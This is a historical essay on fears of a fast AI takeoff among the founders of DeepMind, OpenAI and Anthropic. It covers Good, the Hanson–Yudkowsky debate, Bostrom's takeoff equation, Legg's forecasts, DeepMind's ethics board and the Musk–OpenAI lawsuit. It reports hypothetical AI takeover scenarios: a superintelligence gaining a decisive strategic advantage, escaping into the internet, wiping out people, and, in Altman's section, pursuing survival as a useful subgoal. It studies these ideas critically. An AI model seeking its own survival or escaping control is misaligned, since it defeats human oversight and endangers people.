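# Fear of a fast AI takeoff in the early writing of AI lab founders, 2008–2019

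## What a fast takeoff is, and where the private documents come from

Between 2008 and 2019, the people who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and, later, Anthropic wrote a good deal about the fear that artificial intelligence might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time, and that whoever ran the first such system could then dominate everyone else. Some of this writing was published in blog posts and papers. Much of the rest was in private emails that became public because Elon Musk, who had helped start OpenAI, sued the company.

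Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The takeoff is the transition from AGI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff, which older texts often call a hard takeoff, lasts hours to months, too short for others to catch up or respond. A slow takeoff lasts years, with powerful intermediate systems that many people can see and copy. Takeoff speed is separate from the timeline, which is how long it takes to reach AGI.

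### From Good's machine to the "foom" debate

The idea is older than any of the companies. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on code-breaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

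Good's "unquestionably" goes further than his premises. He described a mechanism, recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the AI doing the improving. His premises show that the machine could build a better successor, but not how much better or how long the work would take. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, total improvement approaches a limit. If each generation needs ten years of experiments, the explosion still happens, but slowly enough for everyone to watch it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky quoted Good's paragraph and then acknowledged that many people had gone on to question it.

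Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, lists this forecast as closed and wrong. The failure counts against his timeline but doesn't affect his argument about takeoff. Good was afraid of the machine, but he also thought the survival of man depended on building it early. The founders' writings often have the same mixture of fear and urgency.

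In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the first long argument about takeoff speed, trading blog posts on whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "go foom". Yudkowsky's institute collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which owns a set of tools that are good at improving one another. The company sells a few minor patents, keeps the main improvements for its own engineers, and repeats the cycle until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but favourable runs of such improvement usually peter out, and he counted no more than three in human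 history strong enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build such a self-improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This head start made the team as strong a candidate for an UberTool scenario as any small group has been, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

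Yudkowsky thought the better comparison was the human brain, which did take over the world. He argued that brains differ from Engelbart's laboratory in how much each gain helps produce the next, and in how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, a property he called recursivity. A better computer mouse does very little to improve the mind that designs the next one. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in teams of people with tools. Neither man had data on machines that do AI research, since none existed, so much of the disagreement depended on which precedent each found natural.

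One of Hanson's posts bears directly on what OpenAI's founders later tried. He listed fifteen factors that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when resources are unequal or a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it narrows when information leaks, standards are shared or firms need each other's products. The gains from farming and industry had spread far more evenly than those from the earliest great innovations, such as life, which left no trace of any rival form. Hanson put this down mainly to information leaking more easily. Anyone who feared that a single competitor would dominate the next big innovation should therefore promote whatever narrows the gap. Hanson had made most of the case for openness, meaning publishing research, code or trained models, as a defence against a single winner seven years before OpenAI existed.

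Yudkowsky accepted the factors but objected to the framing, because a mind more powerful than any other could still be perfectly benevolent if its final goals were good. He worried about what goals the winning AI would have. This is the control problem, the difficulty of making a very capable AI do what its makers intend. Leaks and shared standards don't help solve it, and they may make it worse by giving careless people the same machine as careful ones.

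### Bostrom's equation

Most of the vocabulary in the founders' letters comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book and summarised its chapter on takeoff speed in *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014). Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). His moderate category includes both a five-year takeoff and a three-month one, which nearly everyone would call fast. A founder who had read Bostrom and wrote "fast" may therefore have meant a takeoff lasting days or less.

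Behind the classes is a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. The equation is true by definition, as Grace noted, so its predictions depend entirely on what one assumes about the two terms. While human engineers do the work, optimisation power depends on their number and skill. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so optimisation power grows with the AI's intelligence.

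The speed of takeoff depends heavily on recalcitrance, the bottom of the fraction. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance instead halves each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date, though the model stops describing anything physical well before then. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly, even though the system is improving itself. So recursive self-improvement alone does not produce a fast takeoff. To expect one, one also needs a reason to think that improvements won't get harder to find roughly in proportion to the system's intelligence.

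Bostrom offered several reasons a takeoff might be fast. Researchers might find the one missing insight when everything else was ready. A system that could read at machine speed might absorb the whole internet. A project might buy many times more hardware at once. Success at human level would also attract money and talent, increasing the effort put into improving the system even before the system did most of that work itself. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

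Grace was not persuaded, and hers are still good objections. She asked why a human-level system would still have the internet left to read, when reading was presumably part of how it reached human level, and why a project that could buy cheap, useful hardware would have waited. Developers seem likely to use up such advantages along the way. She also doubted that the crossover was near. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend half a per cent of their working hours searching. Google as a whole then saves 0.05 per cent of its time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times sooner. This feedback has a negligible effect until a project produces most of what it needs for its own work. She granted that Bostrom might still be right, but complained that the chapter gave no quantities for judging whether he was.

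*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review by a researcher then at Arizona State University, collected some other critics' objections to the argument. Hanson held that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is "no one place to improve it" and no way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which might also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. If he is right, recalcitrance rises steeply at the point where Bostrom's argument requires it to stay low. Brundage thought the book had hardly settled the question but had shown that it deserved serious work, which seems a fair assessment for 2015.

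Bostrom's next chapter connects takeoff speed with what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader has a superintelligence for more than five months while the rival has, at best, a machine about as clever as its staff. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the same lead matters far less, because the rival has time to copy the leader's work or poach its staff, and governments have time to step in. Still, a fast takeoff is neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance. A monopolist could reach it slowly, and rapid takeoffs in several places at once would leave nobody on top, at least for a while.

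### Arrival, speed and control

The founders' documents often conflate three worries: that AGI will arrive soon (a short timeline), that it will then improve very quickly (a fast takeoff), and that one person or organisation will decide alone how it is used (unilateral control). Suppose AGI first appears in 2070 and surpasses all human ability over a single weekend, in a dozen countries at once, because everyone has been publishing everything. The timeline is long, the takeoff is fast and nobody has sole control. Now suppose AGI appears next year, takes fifteen years to get far beyond people, and belongs throughout to one company that controls the supply of chips. The timeline is short, the takeoff is slow and control is unilateral.

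An argument for one of these is not necessarily an argument for another. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a later reply to Bostrom, broadly agrees that superhuman AI is quite likely to come, even if it takes a century, but argues at length against a fast takeoff. In their letters, the founders usually don't separate the two questions. One of them reports that progress is faster than expected, which is evidence about the timeline, and in the next paragraph discusses who will rule the world.

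### The people, and the lawsuit

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, proposed the project to him and is now OpenAI's chief executive. Greg Brockman, another co-founder and now its president, kept a diary that became evidence at the trial. Ilya Sutskever, whose recruitment established the new laboratory's reputation, was its chief scientist for years. Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and OpenAI in 2017, later sat on its board, and is the mother of four of Musk's children. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and that OpenAI's founders compared themselves with. Shane Legg founded it with him and had written about machine superintelligence before that. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before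 he left to co-found Anthropic.

Musk first sued early in 2024, complaining that Altman and Brockman had taken his money for a charity and turned it into a business. On 5 March, OpenAI (2024) published *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a short account of the quarrel with four supporting emails, which also said the company would ask the court to dismiss all his claims. Musk dropped that suit and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024. In November his side put a far larger set of emails on the public docket as exhibits. OpenAI (2024) replied a month later with *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which includes its own timeline and more of the correspondence.

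The last and largest release came with the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. By the time the lawyers had chosen a jury, the case had made public thousands of pages of internal documents, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman and Brockman removed as officers, and OpenAI returned to nonprofit status.

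Musk lost on 18 May, when the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, in The Free Press Journal, reported that the limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Those limits explain the cut-off dates that IBTimes Australia gave in *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The dates for the two claims, August 2021 and August 2022, are exactly three and two years before the federal filing. The third cut-off, November 2021, is three years before the filings of November 2024. Musk had argued that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI answered that a man so close to its early workings should have known much sooner.

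Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis based on the court papers, gives the fullest account of what the court did and did not decide. The jurors found that the claims were brought too late, so under the verdict form's instructions they skipped the questions about whether OpenAI had broken its trust. The jury was advisory, and the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its verdict in a written order of 20 May. Anyone reading the emails as history therefore has no court findings about what the founders promised each other or why.

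Musk immediately announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. But the case has a second half, on antitrust and related claims, and a party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the half he had lost. When Mondaq described the case some time after 10 August, she had not granted it, he had not filed a notice of appeal, and the second half was continuing alongside court-ordered mediation. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. Headlines about an xAI appeal to the Ninth Circuit concern a different lawsuit, over trade secrets, as MLex's July 2026 notice shows.

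### Gaps in the record

Musk and OpenAI each published documents to help win their legal fight. OpenAI's timeline of December 2024 has twelve entries, of which nine concern Musk and none concerns how fast AI might improve. The lawsuit was about money, promises and who would be in charge, so lawyers on both sides had most reason to look for letters on those subjects. Discussion of takeoff survives mostly where it appeared alongside them. The exhibits may therefore understate how much the founders discussed a sudden jump in capability, and overstate how much the fear of a single ruler occupied them.

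In the December post, OpenAI blacked out the end of a long February 2016 message from Musk and a passage between Brockman's July 2017 outline of the company's future and his signature. The word "redacted" replaces many names and addresses. Some of these cuts are surely unimportant, but outsiders can't tell which.

Even the visible words are sometimes uncertain. An email Sutskever sent in September 2017, about second thoughts before a final commitment, has been published in two versions. In the court exhibit, he refers to making the commitment "given the non-solicit agreement". On OpenAI's website, the phrase is "even the non-solicit agreement", in brackets. Someone probably misread a scan or retyped a line. The difference doesn't affect the question of takeoff, but it shows that at least one version is not an exact copy, so any argument that depends on a single word in these emails should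 be checked against both.

The largest gap in the written record is the many conversations it mentions but does not contain. In July 2017 Sutskever cut short a written plan for securing hardware, remarking that it was "best to discuss on a call". Nine days later Musk had "a tentative game plan" and wanted to talk at the weekend. For one important meeting that month, on the company's legal structure, the OpenAI post provides only a few lines that Brockman texted to Zilis the same evening. Testimony in 2026 supplied some of what was missing, but it came nine years later and from people with a great deal at stake. After two weeks of testimony, a Bloomberg Law reporter wrote in *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) that she or he had seen no conclusive evidence, and the judge remarked that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe.

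The letters were also written with particular readers in mind. When Sutskever described the future to Musk, he was writing to the man who paid for the computers, and when Musk described DeepMind, he was often urging other people to hurry. This doesn't mean that either man was insincere. DeepMind was not a party to the case, so the exhibits mainly show Hassabis as his competitors saw him while they were raising money to catch up with him.

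## DeepMind's founders before and at the sale to Google, 2008–2014

The best evidence of what DeepMind's founders thought is Shane Legg's public writing and remarks from before he had a company to protect and for about a year afterwards. He worried openly about superhuman machines when few AI researchers did, but he did not commit to a view on how quickly they would follow human-level ones.

### The last chapter of Legg's thesis

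Legg, a New Zealander, trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer before taking a doctorate in Switzerland under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. Legg's thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions that promise the most reward. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but it gave Legg something precise to reason about. He used the same ideas to define intelligence as a number:

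intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. An agent scores well by succeeding in many environments, and the simplest ones count most.

Treating intelligence as one quantity doesn't refute Hanson's point that there is no single place to improve it, because a machine's score could still depend on thousands of separate parts.

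In the last chapter, Legg turned from mathematics to whether superintelligent machines were possible. He wrote that the idea was "almost taboo" among researchers, and he aimed only to show that nobody could rule such machines out. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a large room and draw 10 megawatts. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 75 metres a second, and along the wires in a chip about four million times faster. From the number of connections in the human cortex and how often neurons fire, Legg put the brain's capacity very roughly at 10^16 operations a second. The fastest computer of 2008 reached 10^15. He reckoned that if his estimate was a hundred times too low, a powerful enough computer would be ten years away.

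These figures are good evidence that the human brain is nowhere near the upper limit, but they don't show how quickly a machine would get from our level to that limit. Legg touched on that only once. He wrote that after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, a much larger and more powerful one would "for sure" follow shortly. Then he quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion. But Good was describing a machine that designs its own successor, whereas Legg's prediction could come true simply because people were impressed by the demonstration and paid for a bigger computer. Legg also ended the quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it, which is odd because much of what follows the quotation is about the need to prepare for the problem of controlling such a machine.

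His argument for preparing applies at any takeoff speed, even to a takeoff that lasted twenty years. He wrote that ethical thinking usually lags behind technology, and that people debated even the equality of the sexes for centuries. If society waits until intelligent machines look likely, he argued, it will be too late to think the issues through. On the last page he quoted Lord Acton on absolute power and remarked that a superintelligent machine would come close to having it. He thought power amplifies the intentions behind it, but he did not ask whose intentions those would be, the question that later preoccupied OpenAI's founders.

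### The Halloween scenario

Legg described a much more alarming future on 31 October 2009, in a talk to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009) summarized the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. The last of Legg's 43 slides described the early 2020s. Desktop computers would run at a petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second. Researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward, so many groups would be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and be given access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. Nobody would yet have a practical theory of Friendly AI, meaning AI that stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

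At that point, Wood wrote, superintelligence "might suddenly come into being". "Suddenly" is his interpretation, since the slide as he described it doesn't specify a speed. But the jump could plausibly be fast, because it requires no new invention, only a thousand times more computing power for a program that is already nearly as clever as a person.

Grace later objected to Bostrom that a project able to buy more hardware would already have bought it. In Legg's scenario, groups can't get time on the big machines until they have results to show, which partly answers the objection. But there are many sizes of computer between a desktop and the world's largest, and a group with a promising program would normally try it on something ten times bigger first. Laboratories have increased their computing power in many such steps. The scenario also has no obvious single winner, since Legg expected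 many groups to be at work.

His evidence for the learning algorithms was modest. A scaled-down version of AIXI could learn noughts and crosses, small mazes and a simple form of Pac-Man without being given the best strategies, and it was moving on to draughts. For the brain, he relied on neuroscientists, who typically told him they would understand its reward learning well before 2020. Wood nonetheless thought it reckless to count on AGI taking longer. He also saw no easy way to move researchers into Friendly AI, because they worked independently all over the world.

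### The forecasts and the 2011 interview

Legg also published dated forecasts on his blog and reviewed them at the end of the year. On 31 December 2011 he again left his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the most likely year) of 2025. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

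By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but apparently nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, was a single network that could caption pictures, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Legg's forecast was a few years too early, though much better than Good's record.

Legg's main forecast has hardly changed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he still gives even odds for 2028, though "minimal AGI" now means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects it to take another three to six years to get from there to full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

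In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel began sending AI researchers questions about risk for what became the *Interview series on risks from AI* on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. Kruel introduced Legg as a researcher on theoretical models of superintelligence and did not mention DeepMind. Legg gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, provided that no war or disaster intervened. Legg's blog forecast, taken literally and counted from the end of 2011, puts the 10 and 90 per cent points at about 2021 and 2036. The two forecasts have nearly the same central date, but the range in the interview is about twice as wide, so Legg was evidently surer of the central date than of the spread around it.

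Kruel then asked for the probability that a human-level AGI, running at human speed with a very fast internet connection, would modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours, within days, or within five years.

Legg gave no probabilities. He first objected that "human level" was vague, since any real machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. He suspected that the team who understood the machine, not the machine itself, would scale it up to something significantly superhuman, after which it would probably start to improve itself. He said this self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible," because even the best possible algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from extra computing power, and he concluded, "We just don't know."

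Legg was therefore not predicting a fast takeoff. In Bostrom's later terms, he placed the crossover somewhere above human level and had no idea how steeply recalcitrance would rise beyond it. He also didn't say how long the stage before the crossover would last. It might last weeks if the team only had to rent more computers, or years if it had to build them.

His answer on extinction leaves more room for a sudden jump. Asked about badly built AI, he distinguished between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He put the chance of the first at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. An AI could probably wipe out humanity within a year of reaching human level only if it had become far more capable in that time, or if human ability running on enough computers was already sufficient. The upper figure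 would therefore make a fast takeoff, or something about as dangerous, a very serious possibility. But his range was so wide that he came close to declining to give an estimate.

Legg was firmer in ranking AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought awareness of the danger was too low, but also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. When Kruel asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, Legg called it a chicken-and-egg problem. He said nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky".

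One reader objected that understanding AGI and building it are different projects, because researchers could study a range of designs, check that the range was safe, and only then explore within it. That order would be better if anyone knew how to check. Legg would probably reply that without working systems nobody knows which designs matter. That answer would be very convenient for him, since he had just started a company to build AGI, though he could point out that it was compatible with everything he had written since 2008.

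### Thiel, Musk and the money

Demis Hassabis met Legg at University College London, where Hassabis had taken a PhD in neuroscience, and he had known Mustafa Suleyman since their schooldays. The three founders got an investor through the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference on superhuman AI.

Legg already belonged to that circle. In his thesis he had called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI and listed the speakers at its 2007 conference, including the investor Peter Thiel. The institute gave him a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars, according to a notice for the Halloween talk in *Machine super intelligence* (estropico, 2009).

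The fullest account of what happened next is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a long 2019 article in the magazine 1843. Hassabis refused to be interviewed, and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously. Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the 2010 Summit, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded it. His talk that August was titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". He argued that earlier researchers had failed because they tried either to write down all the rules of thought or to copy the brain's wiring. He proposed to imitate the brain's general methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep to draw lessons from them. His slides carried the DeepMind logo, showing the name in public for the first time. In Hodson's account, the talk was about method and had little to do with what would happen after AGI.

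Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million that DeepMind raised. At the previous year's Summit, he had said his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, not that robots would rise up. He said the world needed new technology to escape economic decline.

Elon Musk invested later, for nearly the opposite reason. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson writes that Musk told Hassabis at SpaceX in 2012 that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of possible disasters. Musk then invested $5 million to monitor the company. This is good evidence that Hassabis talked about the danger from superintelligent machines well before the sale, though the book relied heavily on Musk. It is not evidence about takeoff speed, since AI that developed slowly could also ruin a colony.

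Hassabis's plans also long predate his contact with this circle. A friend from Cambridge recalled that by about twenty, Hassabis had decided what had to be in place before he went into AI. In 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. He ran a games studio, closed it in 2005 and took up neuroscience to understand the brain. DeepMind's mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. When Hassabis later listed what AGI might help with, he began with cancer and climate change.

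There is less material from Suleyman in these years. When he and Hassabis were at school, Hassabis told him that the world needed huge simulations to solve its worst social problems. In a profile of Legg, TIME calls Suleyman a progressive activist, and his first big project at DeepMind was in health care. Neither detail suggests that he joined to prevent an intelligence explosion.

### The terms of the 2014 sale

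Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, reportedly led the deal, and Facebook had reportedly tried to buy the company in 2012. Hustad wrote in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the purchase. An early news report saved at News Sniffer, which tracks changes to articles, attributes the ethics board detail to anonymous sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet.

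Two years later, at a press conference in January 2016, Hassabis confirmed that the board existed. A Guardian reporter asked whether DeepMind would make anything about it public. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," Hassabis replied, adding that the board was internal and discussed confidential matters. The newspaper got no other on-the-record answer in three years of asking. DeepMind would not say who sat on the board or what it discussed.

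The board's powers are known only from anonymous sources. One person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the two companies had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which London barristers drew up in the year before the purchase. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of the Ethics Board, so that Google could not take it over alone. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. Nobody has published the agreement, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions, saying only that ethics and governance had been a priority from its earliest days.

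If Hodson's sources are right, this was an unusually strong condition for a small company to win from a very large one. It would have stopped Google's management from deciding alone what to do with AGI, but it gave the decision to a secret panel that included DeepMind's founders. It would have done little to reassure outsiders who distrusted Hassabis, as OpenAI's founders later did.

The arrangement would also work best in a slow takeoff. A board has to learn that the technology exists, agree that it counts as AGI, and meet, which is quite possible over several years. If a machine went from human level to far beyond it over a weekend, the board might not have time to do any of this unless it had settled the rules beforehand. It is unknown whether the board did so.

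The founders are the source for the limit on military use. Hassabis said after the sale that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Published accounts of the Review Agreement don't show whether it included this promise or how the promise could be enforced. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its own public principles, in a post that Hassabis co-signed.

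Accounts of what became of the board differ. Isaacson describes a safety council that included Musk and met only once, at SpaceX, which left Musk convinced that the council was worthless. Hodson, writing in 2019, described the Ethics Board as still in place, with the founders on it. These may have been two bodies, or one whose membership changed. Neither is known to have made a public decision.

DeepMind's health-care division had its own review panel, whose members were public. The panel ended when Google created a health division in late 2018 and took over DeepMind's health-care team. The comparison is weak, because the panel had no authority over AGI and perhaps no contract behind it, but it was the only DeepMind oversight body that outsiders could watch.

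### Did fear of a fast takeoff shape the plan?

Legg clearly thought about a sudden jump before he co-founded the company. The sale terms, as sources later described them, also put AGI in a different category from ordinary products. Someone who believed in a fast takeoff might well have insisted on such terms.

In their known statements from these years, none of the founders gives a fast takeoff as a reason for starting DeepMind or for selling it. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating for independence and insisted on staying in London, but he may simply have been reluctant to give up control of the company he had built. A general belief that AGI would be powerful and dangerous is enough to explain the rest of the founders' conduct. Hassabis's views on what should happen as AGI gets close are better documented from 2016, when he emailed Musk about open-sourcing AI.

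The sale fits poorly with the fast-takeoff explanation. Google offered money and computing power, and in the Halloween scenario the danger comes when a promising program gets access to far more computing power. A founder who feared that step above all could still have sold, believing that careful people should be the ones to take it. But he would have needed a safety theory beforehand, and Legg predicted in his own slide that there would not be one.

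Legg's chicken-and-egg answer fits the company's behaviour better. He thought that researchers could study the safety of AGI properly only once they had a concrete idea of how it worked, which is a reason to build it and do the safety research alongside. That plan works only if some time passes between the first systems worth studying and the first ones too powerful to control. If the takeoff lasts a few days, researchers will understand the systems too late. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI, and he told TIME that he saw a 70 per cent chance of the problem being solved by 2028, the same year for which he gives even odds on minimal AGI.

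## Public warnings by Musk and Altman, 2014–2015

Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind to keep watch on it, and he began warning the public about AI in the months after Google bought the company. Sam Altman followed with two blog posts in early 2015. Neither man had his own AI laboratory yet, but they founded one together later that year. Musk said very little about how fast a takeoff would be. Altman discussed it more, but the mathematics he used to support his view doesn't quite work.

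### Musk in 2014

In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye on" AI because he thought the outcome could be dangerous, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He had also joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in investing $40 million in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain.

Musk's best-known warnings are two tweets from early August 2014. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced both in full. In one, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other, he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Both tweets are about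 how bad the outcome could be and whether people would still be in charge, and Musk didn't say when AI would become dangerous or how fast it would develop. AI could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons even if that took thirty years, though people who had read Bostrom's book might have assumed Musk meant a fast takeoff.

Musk came closest to discussing the speed of a takeoff on 8 October 2014, at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) quotes him as saying that nobody realised how quickly AI was advancing, and that the effect would be very bad if a machine was "involved in recursive self-improvement" and had a harmful goal. His example was a spam filter that decides the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people. The remark about current progress concerns the timeline, and the spam filter is an example of the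 control problem. Self-improvement is the usual mechanism for a fast takeoff, but Musk mentioned it only as something that would make a bad goal worse, and he didn't say how long it would take. He also said that the catastrophe would probably follow people to Mars, although two years earlier he had told Hassabis that a Mars colony could preserve humanity.

On 24 October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an audience member asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field and whether AI was anywhere near ready. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he answered neither question. He guessed that AI was probably our biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He then compared AI researchers to the man in the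 story who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but fails. The comparison is entirely about control, not how long AI will take to arrive.

Musk gave a timeframe only in a message he didn't mean to publish. It appeared on the website Edge as a comment below "The Myth of AI", a sceptical piece by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and vanished within minutes. His spokespeople confirmed that he had written it as an email to Edge's founder, John Brockman, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. In the fullest text, which is in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Musk wrote that progress in artificial general intelligence was "close to exponential", that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was, and that there was a risk of "something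 seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most.

Musk's forecast of serious danger between 2019 and 2024 was much more alarming than that of DeepMind's co-founder Legg, who in 2011 had given human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2018 and even odds by 2028. The two forecasts are compatible if AI well short of human level can be seriously dangerous, but Musk didn't say what he had in mind. A LessWrong thread, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, began with the observation that his phrase could cover anything from a stock-market crash to the end of the world. One reader asked how anyone would measure whether knowledge was growing exponentially, which Musk hadn't explained. Another proposed a bet in which Musk would receive $100 immediately and pay back a very large sum in ten years if AGI hadn't arrived. These terms would have let him spend the money before any takeoff made it worthless,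 but the bet was on the arrival of AGI, and he had predicted only danger.

In the rest of the comment, Musk wrote that the leading companies recognised the danger but believed they could shape "digital superintelligences" and stop bad ones from escaping into the internet, which he doubted. If he expected superintelligences within his ten-year window, he expected both AGI and much of the takeoff to happen within a decade. This is the closest he came to a takeoff forecast in his public or leaked remarks that year, and it depends on reading two separate sentences together.

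### Altman's case for fear

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman wrote that what he called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. Like Legg, he compared it with an engineered virus. He thought the virus was more likely to cause a disaster, but that some people would probably survive it.

Altman's account of the danger is close to Bostrom's. A machine needn't hate people to wipe them out, just as we wash our hands without ill will towards bacteria, because for most goals it could use resources that people are using. Programs work towards a "fitness function", the quantity their makers tell them to increase. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, Altman had learned that they often do so in ways nobody predicted. Someone would probably tell a program to survive and reproduce eventually, and even if nobody did, surviving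 would help it achieve many other goals.

None of this depends on the speed of AI progress, which Altman discussed in a single paragraph. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", and that things could get out of control very quickly. He added in brackets that it might also be more gradual, so that "we may barely perceive it happening". The paragraph shows that he took a fast takeoff seriously, but it isn't really a forecast of one, since these two possibilities cover nearly every outcome.

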